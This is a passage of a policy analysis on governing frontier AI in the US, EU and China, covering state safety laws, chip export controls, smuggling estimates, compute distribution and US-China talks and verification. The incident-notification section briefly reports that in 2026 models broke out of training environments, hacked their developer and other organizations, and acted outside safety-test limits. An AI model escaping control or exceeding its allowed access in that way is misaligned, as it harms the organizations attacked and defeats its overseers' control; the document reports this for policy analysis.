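California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. These capabilities include helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and escaping the developer's control. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

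New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text as California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and fines for repeat violations go up to $3 million, three times California's maximum. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

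The law's coverage depends on thresholds of computing power and revenue, so the number of developers is no obstacle. A tenth company that passed the thresholds would have the same duties as the other nine. The weak point is the fine, since Anthropic's annual gross profit works out to $20,000 about every 20 seconds and the full $1 million roughly every 18 minutes. Public embarrassment, customers and investors probably influence these companies more.

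Audits would help most with the second check. Under the California and New York laws, the developer describes its own tests, and outsiders have little to compare the description with. An auditor can at least establish whether the developer did what it promised.

American enforcers also have a financial interest in the companies, although the states don't buy shares. Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco, and California collects income tax when their employees sell shares. That could be a large sum after a listing the size of Anthropic's. A state attorney general doesn't depend on that money the way a city fund manager depends on a share price, but a governor who has to balance the budget might hesitate to support stricter rules.

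The federal government is the other threat to these laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 opposed state regulation of AI, but an order generally can't override state law without an act of Congress. Congress could pass an act that overrides all three laws and leaves nothing binding in their place.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must prove another way that it complies with the Act. A company therefore gains much less by refusing to sign than it would if the commitments were purely voluntary.

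The code is also more demanding than the state laws in some respects. Companies have to define risk tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might reach it. They must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

The EU does better than the American states on the first two checks, since a fine of 3 percent of global turnover is large enough to matter and the Act reaches foreign companies that offer models in Europe. The EU has little stake in the American developers, but it does have a stake in Mistral, the French developer. European governments that want a local champion could press for leniency, as Chinese cities might.

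### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Until February 2026, it promised to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate. It then dropped the promise, citing a collective action problem in which a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. The policy director at METR, a research organization that had helped develop the original framework, warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually without ever crossing a clear line.

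Anthropic is one of only three companies at the top of the capability rankings, so its decision suggests, like the race models, that having few developers doesn't guarantee restraint.

The timing also shows a gap in California's SB 53, which had taken effect the month before. The law requires a developer to follow its published framework but doesn't set how much the framework must promise, so the developer can revise it and follow the weaker version instead.

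Other evidence supports the opposite view. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January to improve its safeguards. Neither company was legally required to delay training.

These delays are longer than we would expect from the race model. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less than six weeks, so it could lose first place by delaying about two months. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI was slowing down too, which makes waiting less risky, and that mutual restraint is easier with only two companies in the lead. But the companies chose these delays and can end them at any time. In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the American industry should not pause unilaterally unless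 China was part of a global pause. The delays are evidence that the leaders will sometimes hold back, but the February decision is evidence that they won't commit to doing so.

### How many developers each rule reaches

The table covers the seven companies on each side that have been, or may have been, within six months of the frontier in the past year. It gives the number of these developers that each binding rule covers, or that are known to have accepted or drawn on each voluntary one. The figures for the state laws assume that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon have each trained a model above the computing threshold.

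No Chinese developer yet faces a binding domestic rule that limits catastrophic capabilities, while at least five of the seven Western developers have to publish and follow a framework. The difference comes from what each government chose to regulate, not from how concentrated the industry is. The Western laws would work the same way with twice as many companies, and China's filing rule already covers all seven of its developers.

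| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main subject | China (of 7) | West (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese filing and security assessment | Binding | Content and reliability | 7 | 0 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | Content and catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | General testing | at least 3 | 0 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Catastrophic risk | 2 | at least 4 |
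| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework | Voluntary | Catastrophic risk | at least 1 | 0 |
| Chinese safety benchmark, July 2026 | In preparation | Content and reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese standards announced in November 2026 | Planned | Whole life cycle | 0 (at least 3 likely) | 0 |
| DeepSeek's risk policy | Internal | Catastrophic risk | 1 | 0 |
| MiniMax's limits on M4 | Internal | Cyberattacks | 1 | 0 |
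| California's SB 53 | Binding | Catastrophic risk | 0 to 2 | 5 to 6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | 0 to 2 | 5 to 6 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | 0 to 2 | 5 to 6 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Binding (code optional) | Catastrophic risk | 0 to 7, depending on sales in Europe | 5 to 7 |

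## Judging whether compute controls can hold

Compute controls can bind the companies that make, sell or house chips, so the number of Chinese developers may matter less for these controls than for safety standards.

Compute controls can be export controls or domestic controls. American export controls try to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies, which will pay well above the American price for them. Domestic controls are a government's rules about compute on its own territory, such as requiring data-centre owners to report any customer that starts a very large training run. The Chinese government could enforce domestic rules through its power over land, electricity and state-owned companies, whereas the American government can reach Chinese buyers only through suppliers and middlemen. China could therefore still control how chips are used within its borders even if large numbers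 of them get past American export controls.

For either kind, an analyst needs to know who holds the chips, how many sites house them, who sold them, and which of these facts an outsider can check.

### The American rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, has built up these restrictions:

- **Sales to China.** American companies can't sell their most advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2026 the Bureau has judged licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before that, it presumed it would refuse them.
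- **Sales to Chinese companies abroad.** A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence too. This rule dates from November 2023, and the Bureau restated it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).
- **Rented chips.** Since November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
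- **Risky destinations.** Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless they are going to an American-headquartered company.

The rule on rented chips closes a large gap, because a Chinese developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the Bureau was mapping this legal trade after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

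"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 reaches about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800).

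A limit of 760 H100s is strict. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that many chips cost about $36,500 a day, so the $535,000 that MiniMax reportedly spent on its M1 model would rent them for about 15 days. A developer could do useful work below the limit but could not train a frontier model. It would need 66 data centres under the limit to gather 50,000 H100s, and the rule counts data centres that pool their resources over a network as one.

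The rule has two weaker points. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. A centre that ignores the deadline faces "future export restrictions", which hardly matter to an owner who has all the chips it wants. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a customer sees. ByteDance and Alibaba run huge recommender systems, and the same chips can often run a language model. Moonshot and Zhipu have no such business, so the exemption could favour the large Chinese companies over the start-ups.

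### Enforcement and the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provided Chinese companies with computing from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, which it denies. According to the official timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The department did not put Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until November 23, 2026 (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

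The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had cut the company off. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the Commerce Department stalled the listing for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The government knew who the middleman was, and the main obstacle to a faster response in this case was disagreement among its own officials rather than the number of Chinese buyers.

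Megaspeed also shows why the number of middlemen can matter more than the number of developers. Suppose investigators can shut down ten middlemen a year. They stop half the trade if it runs through 20 middlemen of equal size, but only a tenth if it runs through 100. Seven developers that all rent from the same supplier are easier to cut off than one large company that rents from thirty.

### How many chips arrived illegally

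Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI calculate a chip's value in this unit by dividing its peak speed for 8-bit operations by that of an H100.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

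The documented amount equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources. An analyst can use that figure to see how much the uncertainty matters:

| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 35% |
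| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 2.8 million | 57% |

Even the low estimate is too large for an analyst to call the controls watertight. At the high estimate, smuggling would have supplied more than half of the country's AI compute.

Trade records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 80,000 chips, a modest part of the median estimate. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, because China may record a server by where it was made, while Malaysia records the first place it was shipped, such as Hong Kong.

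Smuggling estimates for different periods are easy to confuse. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organization, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 doesn't contradict this, because it covers several years and counts H100-equivalents rather than chips.

ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate is 2.7 million H100-equivalents, but it includes computing that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. A colleague then estimated demand from Chinese companies' workloads and got 2.8 million. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate came a day after the first and involved a lot of guesswork.

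### Licensed chips and Chinese chips

Counting chips overstates how much computing power China buys legally. Suppliers legally delivered about a million Nvidia chips to China in 2024, according to Epoch AI, but most were versions that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. One of these, the H20, has about 15 percent of the H100's peak speed, so a million H20s would equal about 150,000 H100s.

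The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so each licensed H200 adds at least one H100-equivalent. A few hundred thousand of them would add more compute than all the H20s sold in 2024. Legal sales are hard to count because the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps individual licences confidential.

China's own chips can't yet replace those that export controls block. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) calculates that Chinese factories could make enough processors for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027, or over 6 million if yields and the share of capacity given to AI both rise. But each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. Three foreign companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) control the world market, and American rules ban sales of this memory to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than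 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent as much each year through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese memory alone.

The export controls depend on a small number of sellers: Nvidia and a few other chip designers, the factories that make their chips, and three memory companies. Another Chinese AI developer like Zhipu wouldn't add a seller, so a successful Chinese memory maker would weaken the controls far more.

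### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, but the best Chinese models are only about three months behind. Both facts are well supported, so the controls have not kept Chinese developers from getting close to the frontier. Goujon and colleagues attribute the small gap to better algorithms, evasion of the controls, legal loopholes, and distillation from American models.

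The shortage still hinders Chinese developers, who repeatedly name compute as a main constraint. It also limits how many customers they can serve, which reduces the income that pays for their next models. The controls may therefore slow the spread of Chinese AI more than the development of its best models.

The November rule should provide a better test. Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies under two policies. In the strict case, Washington enforces the smuggling and rental rules and withdraws H200 licences. In the transactional case, it lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers.

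| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

In 2030, strict enforcement would make the American advantage more than three times as large if Chinese chip output grows slowly, but less than twice as large if output grows quickly. Some members of Congress therefore want allied countries to stop servicing the foreign machines in Chinese chip factories.

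An analyst can judge the rule by the Chinese models released in the second half of 2027, most of which will have been trained under it. A lag of six months or more would suggest that rented chips had been important, while a lag still near three months would suggest that developers had found other chips or needed fewer than outsiders assumed.

### What more buyers change

Having many developers could weaken export controls by giving smugglers more customers. It could also lead more city governments to protect evasion, because those that have invested in a developer want it to have chips. Beijing's vouchers repay 30 percent of the cost of computing on foreign chips, according to American Affairs. Unless officials check how a data centre obtained its chips, some of that money may reward smuggling. These incentives give cities a motive to tolerate smuggling but don't prove that they do. Stronger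 evidence would be a tender in which a local state-owned company asks for banned chips, or a court case showing that smuggled chips went to a city's data centre.

But more buyers spread scarce chips more thinly. If the whole 2.7 million H100-equivalents were split equally among frontier developers, seven developers would have about 390,000 each, while three would have 900,000 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or up to about 1.3 million each on average. By keeping more companies in the race, China's cities may be helping to prevent any one company from matching an American leader's largest training runs.

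Real developers have very unequal amounts of compute. ByteDance's model team should have more than seven times as much as DeepSeek by the end of 2026. A B300 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so DeepSeek's compute of fewer than 50,000 B300-equivalents equals at most about 110,000 H100-equivalents. If StepFun and Zhipu, the developers most likely to owe their place to local money, each had that maximum, together they would have about 8 percent of China's compute. Losing them would hardly change the number of chips Washington is trying to stop, and their orders would probably go to ByteDance or Alibaba.

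### China's data-centre boom

A domestic compute control has to work wherever the chips are. China's Eastern Data, Western Computing plan was meant to put data centres where power is cheap, but local governments did not follow it. In 2023 and 2024, developers and officials proposed more than 500 data-centre projects, many of them outside the west, according to ChinaTalk. Many of the centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and more than 100 projects have been scrapped. The central planning agency has tightened approvals.

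These numbers measure different things. A proposed data centre may not get built, a finished one may hold few AI chips, and those chips may have no customers. If a centre has 1,000 H100-equivalents and runs at 25 percent, its customers are using the equivalent of 250 H100s. An idle centre still matters to a regulator because its owner needs tenants and has little reason to ask what they are training.

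Cities also use subsidies to steer developers towards Chinese chips. Beijing repays 40 percent of the bill for computing on Chinese chips and 30 percent for foreign ones. A job priced at 100 yuan on foreign chips costs the developer 70 yuan after the voucher, and so would the same job priced at about 117 yuan on Chinese chips. The higher rate makes up for a price difference of at most 17 percent. Goujon and colleagues estimate that Chinese AI hardware needs about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same work, so the subsidy alone probably isn't enough to get a frontier developer to choose Chinese chips. It may be enough for a small company with a modest job.

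A switch to Chinese chips would weaken American control and strengthen Beijing's. Huawei makes most of the leading Chinese AI chips, so the Chinese government could trace them from one company to their buyers. It has no comparable record of smuggled Nvidia chips, whose owners have reasons to hide them.

### Working out Guizhou's computing power

People often cite Guizhou as an example of how widely China has spread its compute. An American Affairs essay reports that the province's capacity should reach 190 exaFLOPS (190 billion billion operations per second) in 2026, across more than 50 data centres. The essay equates this to roughly 47,000 H100s, about a quarter of what xAI has at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which implies about 188,000 H100s there.

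The conversion works as follows:

1. 190 exaFLOPS is 190,000 petaFLOPS.
2. Dividing by 47,000 chips gives about 4 petaFLOPS per chip.
3. An H100 reaches 4 petaFLOPS only in 8-bit arithmetic and only when it can skip calculations that involve zeros. Without that shortcut it reaches about 2 petaFLOPS, and in 16-bit arithmetic about 1.

The province's figure doesn't come with a stated precision, and Chinese statistics on AI computing often use 16 bits. The result changes by a factor of four:

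| Arithmetic behind the 190 exaFLOPS | H100s in Guizhou | Compared with Memphis | Average per centre | Time for an average centre to do 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 47,500 | 25% | 950 | 8.3 years |
| 8-bit | 95,000 | 51% | 1,900 | 4.2 years |
| 16-bit | 190,000 | 101% | 3,800 | 2.1 years |

The last column assumes 50 centres whose chips run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. At the same utilization, Memphis would finish the same run in about 15 days. Even a run a tenth the size of California's 10^26 threshold would take an average Guizhou centre 2.5 to 10 months.

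The comparison with Memphis is therefore uncertain for Guizhou as a whole, which may have a quarter of Memphis's compute or just as much. It holds for individual sites, because the average centre in Guizhou has at most 2 percent of Memphis's compute on any of the three readings.

The usual mistake is to count sites and ignore their size and chips. This leads to the claim that China has dispersed its frontier compute across 50 places in one province, even though the average site there could not train a frontier model in a useful time. A sign of this mistake is a report that gives the number of data centres but not the chips in each, or gives exaFLOPS without the numerical precision.

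However, the size of the largest sites matters more to a regulator than the average, which can hide how large they are. If one Guizhou centre held half the province's total, it would have between 24,000 and 95,000 H100s and could do 10^26 operations in one to four months.

Electricity supply helps to identify sites that could train frontier models. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site like the one in Memphis needs around 260 megawatts. Chinese hardware would need about 660 megawatts for the same work. An average Guizhou data centre would draw only 1 to 5 megawatts with Nvidia chips. But Gui'an New Area, which has more than 26 of the province's major data centres, is building a substation that will add 4 gigawatts. That is enough for several sites the size of Memphis, so Guizhou could train frontier models if it gets the chips.

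### Who owns the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. People sometimes quote this as a share of American compute, but it is a share of the world's. An analyst can convert it roughly:

1. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so the five companies owned about 14.2 million.
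2. China had about 1.9 million, by the median estimate above.
3. That leaves 3.9 million for everyone else, including smaller American companies, Europe and the Gulf states.
4. If American companies owned all of the remainder, the big five would still have 78 percent of American-owned compute (14.2 ÷ 18.1).

The true share is higher, since foreign companies own some of that remainder. Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice China's total, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI).

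The Chinese share is harder to estimate. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI combines this with analysts' estimates and the companies' spending to estimate who owns the chips. Smuggled and rented chips don't show up in such disclosures. The best starting point is ByteDance, whose 360,000 B300-equivalents come to about 810,000 H100-equivalents, or 30 percent of the 2.7 million. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together hold 60 percent if the other two each have half as much as ByteDance, and 45 percent if each has a quarter as much.

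That is a guess, and its dates don't match, because the ByteDance figure is a projection for the end of 2026. That figure also covers only the company's model team, not the chips behind its video apps. Still, the estimate suggests that Chinese compute is less concentrated than American compute, but much more concentrated than a map of data centres implies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese start-ups rent much of their compute from large cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts chip users separately from owners. A rule requiring owners to report their large customers would also cover the companies that rent from them, so a government would need the cooperation of perhaps ten companies in the United States and not many more in China.

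### Whether local building disperses frontier compute

Local competition has clearly spread out data centres, but it has done much less to spread out their ownership. The companies with data centres in Guizhou, for example, include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. If Beijing wanted to limit large training runs, it could order those companies' headquarters to comply instead of inspecting 50 sites in the mountains. State-owned grid companies could also report any site that draws more than, say, 50 megawatts.

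Dispersal would become a problem if developers learned to train one model across many small sites. Slow connections between sites make this inefficient, but the Eastern Data, Western Computing plan includes building fast links between clusters. A domestic rule should therefore count linked sites together, as the American rule on rented chips does.

Local governments could also obstruct compute controls. A province with idle centres and debts to repay would resist a rule that drove away tenants, and it could be slow to report those tenants. But such provinces mostly have small centres that no frontier developer wants. The conflict would be serious only where a local government had helped pay for a very large site, so an analyst should check the few largest centres for local government shareholders and can ignore the rest.

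The overseas data centres are harder for Beijing to control, because China's grid companies and planning agency have no reach over a Chinese developer's training in Malaysia, even though they do over its headquarters. If the November rule works, some of that computing will move back to China, where it will be easier for Beijing to monitor and harder for Washington. A strict American export control could therefore make a Chinese domestic control easier to enforce, while leaving American officials with less evidence about whether Beijing was enforcing it.

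## Judging whether an international agreement can hold

Governments sign international agreements, so China and the United States could reach one without a single developer in the room. The number of developers still affects whether the agreement works, in three ways:

1. Each government has to bind all of its own developers. If one company ignores the rule, its country is in breach.
2. The other side will want to check compliance, and more companies can mean more places to inspect.
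3. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives its abilities to people in countries that never signed. With more developers, more companies might publish.

An analyst should judge these effects against the text of a specific agreement, because a promise to share warnings requires much less of companies than a limit on training does. So far the two governments have agreed on much less than the headlines suggest.

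### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Earlier talks between the United States and China achieved little. Officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new dialogue. It was not a formal agreement, and each side already favoured the policy for its own reasons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American administration.

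Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks between their governments but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They met again in Washington on September 24 and in Shenzhen on November 19.

A cautious reader of these meetings would count as agreed only what both governments published. The Washington summit produced two such points. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). However, the White House reported that both sides would now call the technology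 "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version still uses "AI".

Neither government has explained in detail what the incident channel is for. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each government would have to tell the other.

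The Shenzhen meeting does worse on the test. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action.

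China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It shares with Bessent's version only a general wish for human control. Even if Beijing confirmed Bessent's version, the agreement would apply to armed forces, not AI developers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

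The dialogue itself may produce more. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Wider bodies and proposals

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents the body to developing countries as a way to share AI so that a few American companies don't dominate it (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Many governments want access to AI more than they want limits on it. An international dialogue on AI governance last summer drew over 1,500 written submissions, in which governments were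 the only group that ranked building capacity first and most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

On September 23 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for common rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three stages:

1. Countries start with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
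2. They build systems to verify one another's commitments.
3. They set up a global system of alerts.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed development before and would again. The companies have a motive to involve governments. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead when he announced a slowdown at Anthropic earlier that month.

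The American government doesn't want these efforts to grow into a regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Britain would therefore be asking other countries for commitments before it had a dedicated AI law of its own.

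| Initiative | Who takes part | What they have promised or proposed | Companies bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington summit, September 2026 | China and the United States | A dialogue and an incident channel | None |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | China and the United States | By American accounts, undefined guardrails and human involvement in major military actions | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and 28 other countries | Sharing AI | None known |
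| Amodei's proposal | No government yet | A ban on one use, then verification, then alerts | None |
| Altman's proposal | No government yet | Shared incident reports | None |
| Manchester Compact | G20 countries, if they agree | Oversight, disclosure and independent checks | None |

A headline about agreed guardrails does not show that AI developers face a limit if the article quotes only one government and names no duty that a company could breach.

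MacCarthy and Schonander think this modesty is right. They want officials to exchange technical practices on a short list of risks, without either side restraining itself in return for a concession. The number of developers hardly matters in such an exchange, because neither government has to impose limits on companies. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours the kind of deal that would place some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. The number of developers would matter there, because governments would have to bind companies to those constraints.

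### How inspectors could check

Most published proposals for verification start with chips, which are easier to find than software. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups. Some, such as checking satellite images and customs records, can be used without the suspected country's consent, while others, such as inspecting data centres, require it. The rest depend on the hardware, such as chips that report their location.

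Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check limits on large training runs:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model that the chip is training.
2. The developer keeps enough records to prove how its training produced that snapshot.
3. Inspectors track chip sales, so that nobody can assemble a large stock of chips they don't know about.

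Both proposals need a nearly complete list of chips, which is a problem in China because of smuggling, but they don't need the number of developers to be low.

### Three possible agreements

Suppose the agreements must bind eight developers in China and four in the United States. The eight are the seven possible members of China's frontier group and Tencent. The four are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, leaving out Amazon and xAI. This gap is wider than the December count supports, so if the agreements work in this case, they should also work with the real numbers.

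| Agreement | Who must comply in China | Who must comply in the United States | What the other side would verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Eight developers, and the agency that passes on their reports | Four developers, and the agency that passes on their reports | Whether the government had reported incidents that outsiders discovered |
| Ban on helping to make biological weapons | Eight developers, weaker developers, and anyone who retrains an open-weight model | Four developers, weaker developers, and anyone who retrains an open-weight model | Test results before release, or the model itself if its weights are public |
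| Cap on training compute | Eight developers and the owners of large data centres | Four developers and the owners of large data centres | Chips, electricity use and training records |

### Incident notification

The events of summer 2026 suggest how often governments would use the channel. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organizations. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of safety tests.

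Three of these four developers are American, so if the channel had existed, Washington would probably have had more to report than Beijing despite having fewer developers. The number of incidents depends on how capable the models are and how hard people test them, as well as on the number of companies.

Extra developers could even make it harder for a government to hide incidents. Suppose each developer has a serious incident every two years, and outsiders discover 60 percent of incidents on their own. Eight developers would have four incidents a year, and if the government tried to hide them all, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one came out (1 − 0.4⁴). With four developers, and so two incidents a year, the chance would be 84 percent.

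Having eight developers instead of four therefore doesn't make this agreement much harder to keep. The undefined term "incident" is a much bigger problem. The American proposal covered incidents related to national security, and a government could argue that a model hacking a company in its own country didn't qualify. The American side also lacks a clear route for reports, because the state laws require developers to report incidents to state officials, who have no part in the channel with Beijing.

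### A ban on helping to make biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits the weapons themselves, and China and the United States are both parties to it, but it has no inspectors. An AI agreement would also require developers to test whether a model could help someone build such a weapon, and to block or withhold the model if it could.

This duty has to cover companies behind the frontier too, because a model can be dangerous without being among the best in the world. Including those up to a year behind would raise the number of companies covered to as many as 11 in China and 10 in the West.

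A single failure matters more here than in the other agreements because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They can also remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. By contrast, a company that sells access to a closed model can cut off the service when it discovers a problem.

Suppose each developer that publishes its weights has a 5 percent chance a year of releasing a model that crosses the line. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 34 percent with eight such developers and 19 percent with four. A government can get the same reduction without shutting down any company if four of the eight keep their strongest models closed.

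Open weights also make a ban easier to verify. An American laboratory can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it for dangerous knowledge without asking permission. China has no equivalent access to the strongest American models. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and the American government still limits its successor, Mythos 5, to approved users in the United States. China would have to trust the developer's own test results or negotiate access to models that the American government treats as a security risk.

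### A cap on training compute

A cap would forbid any training run above a set number of operations. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, lists the largest publicly known training runs of 2025 in the United States and China. xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 operations, about 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which used 1.5 × 10^25.

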